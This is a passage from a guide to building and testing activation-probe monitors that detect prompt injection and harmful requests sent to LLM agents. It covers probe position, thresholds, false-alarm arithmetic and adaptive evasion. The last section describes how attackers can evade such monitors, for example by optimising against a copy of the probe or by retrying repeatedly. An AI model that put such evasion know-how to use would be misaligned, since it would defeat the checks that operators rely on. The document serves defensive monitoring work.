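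Results should be reported separately for each attack family, because the best token position can differ. In Fomin's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, monitoring the last template token caught 65% of plainly harmful requests in one dataset, while monitoring the last token of the user's message caught 43%. On a dataset of attacks sent by email, the template token caught 29% and the user-message token caught 71%.

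Averages can hide such reversals. When David and Fomin tested a neutral suffix on Llama, the average AUROC barely changed, but the score fell from 83 to 63 on one dataset and rose on others.

If every layer fails, the training data is a more likely cause than the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues trained probes at the first, middle and last layers of three models and tested them on a new collection of harmful requests. The probes caught 23% to 33% of the requests at the first layer, 32% to 46% at the middle layer and 34% to 43% at the last. These are detection rates at a fixed threshold, so part of the failure may come from a shift in all the scores, which the next step can correct.

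### Step 5: set the threshold on normal traffic

For a false-alarm rate of f on harmless inputs, the operator scores a sample of normal traffic and sets the threshold so that a share f of the sample scores above it. This requires no attack examples, but the sample must have the same format as the real inputs. Liu tested fifteen text detectors, and one of them flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of harmless outputs from a customer-service benchmark. Another gave its highest possible score to a password-change confirmation. These detectors don't read activations, but a probe's scores can also shift between formats.

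The actual false-positive rate will also differ from the target. Kale and Vishwanath set their probe's threshold to flag 1% of normal outputs in seen applications, but on unseen tasks it flagged between 0% and 11%, depending on the model. When they set the threshold on the test application's own traffic, the range was 0% to 16%. The operator should therefore measure the rate again on fresh traffic.

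Small differences in this rate have large effects because attacks are rare. With N inputs, of which a share π are attacks, a monitor with recall r and false-alarm rate f raises

true alarms = N · π · r, false alarms = N · (1 − π) · f.

Take a million tool outputs with 1% attacks, a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

true alarms = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 9,500
false alarms = 1,000,000 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 9,900

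Slightly more than half of the alarms are false, and the monitor misses 500 attacks. If each alarm triggers a one-second check by a slower model, the checks take about 5.4 hours of computing. At a false-alarm rate of 11%, the highest measured with the first threshold, the monitor would raise 108,900 false alarms.

The 95% is an optimistic estimate of general recall, since Kale and Vishwanath measured it on successful attacks in familiar applications. They also note that an attack rate of 1% is higher than estimates for web pages. The rate depends on where the agent browses. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and a sharp increase beyond rank 100,000.

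Harmless instructions increase the number of outputs sent to the second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that their probe would send about 21,000 of every million outputs to this check in seen applications. If a tenth of normal outputs contained an instruction to a human reader, the number would rise to 32,000.

A strict threshold can prevent many of the false alarms that a probe's shortcut would cause, because most clean twins of harmful inputs then score below it. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe with matched negatives caught 74%, at similar false alarm rates. A developer should therefore compare both probes at the threshold the monitor will use.

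### Step 6: test altered and adaptive inputs

After fixing the layer, position and threshold, the developer can test the probe on harmful inputs changed in ways an attacker might try, such as misspelling, encoding, translating or reformatting them. The developer should make the same changes to harmless examples, because otherwise a probe that flags every misspelled message could score well.

The last test is an attacker who responds to the monitor. Neither Fomin nor Kale and Vishwanath tried this, and Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. A search that tries only to fool the agent leaves the probe largely untested. A search that tries only to lower the probe's score may produce text that the agent ignores. The measure should therefore be

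evasion rate = (attempts that the agent carries out without an alarm) / (all attempts).

The attacker's access also matters. Someone attacking a hosted product may learn only whether the system blocked a call, while someone with an open model's weights can train a copy of the probe and optimise against it. Both can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of evading the monitor, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

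Developers will want to add the successful attacks to the training data. They then need to search for new attacks on the retrained probe, because its score on the old ones shows only that it has learned those.
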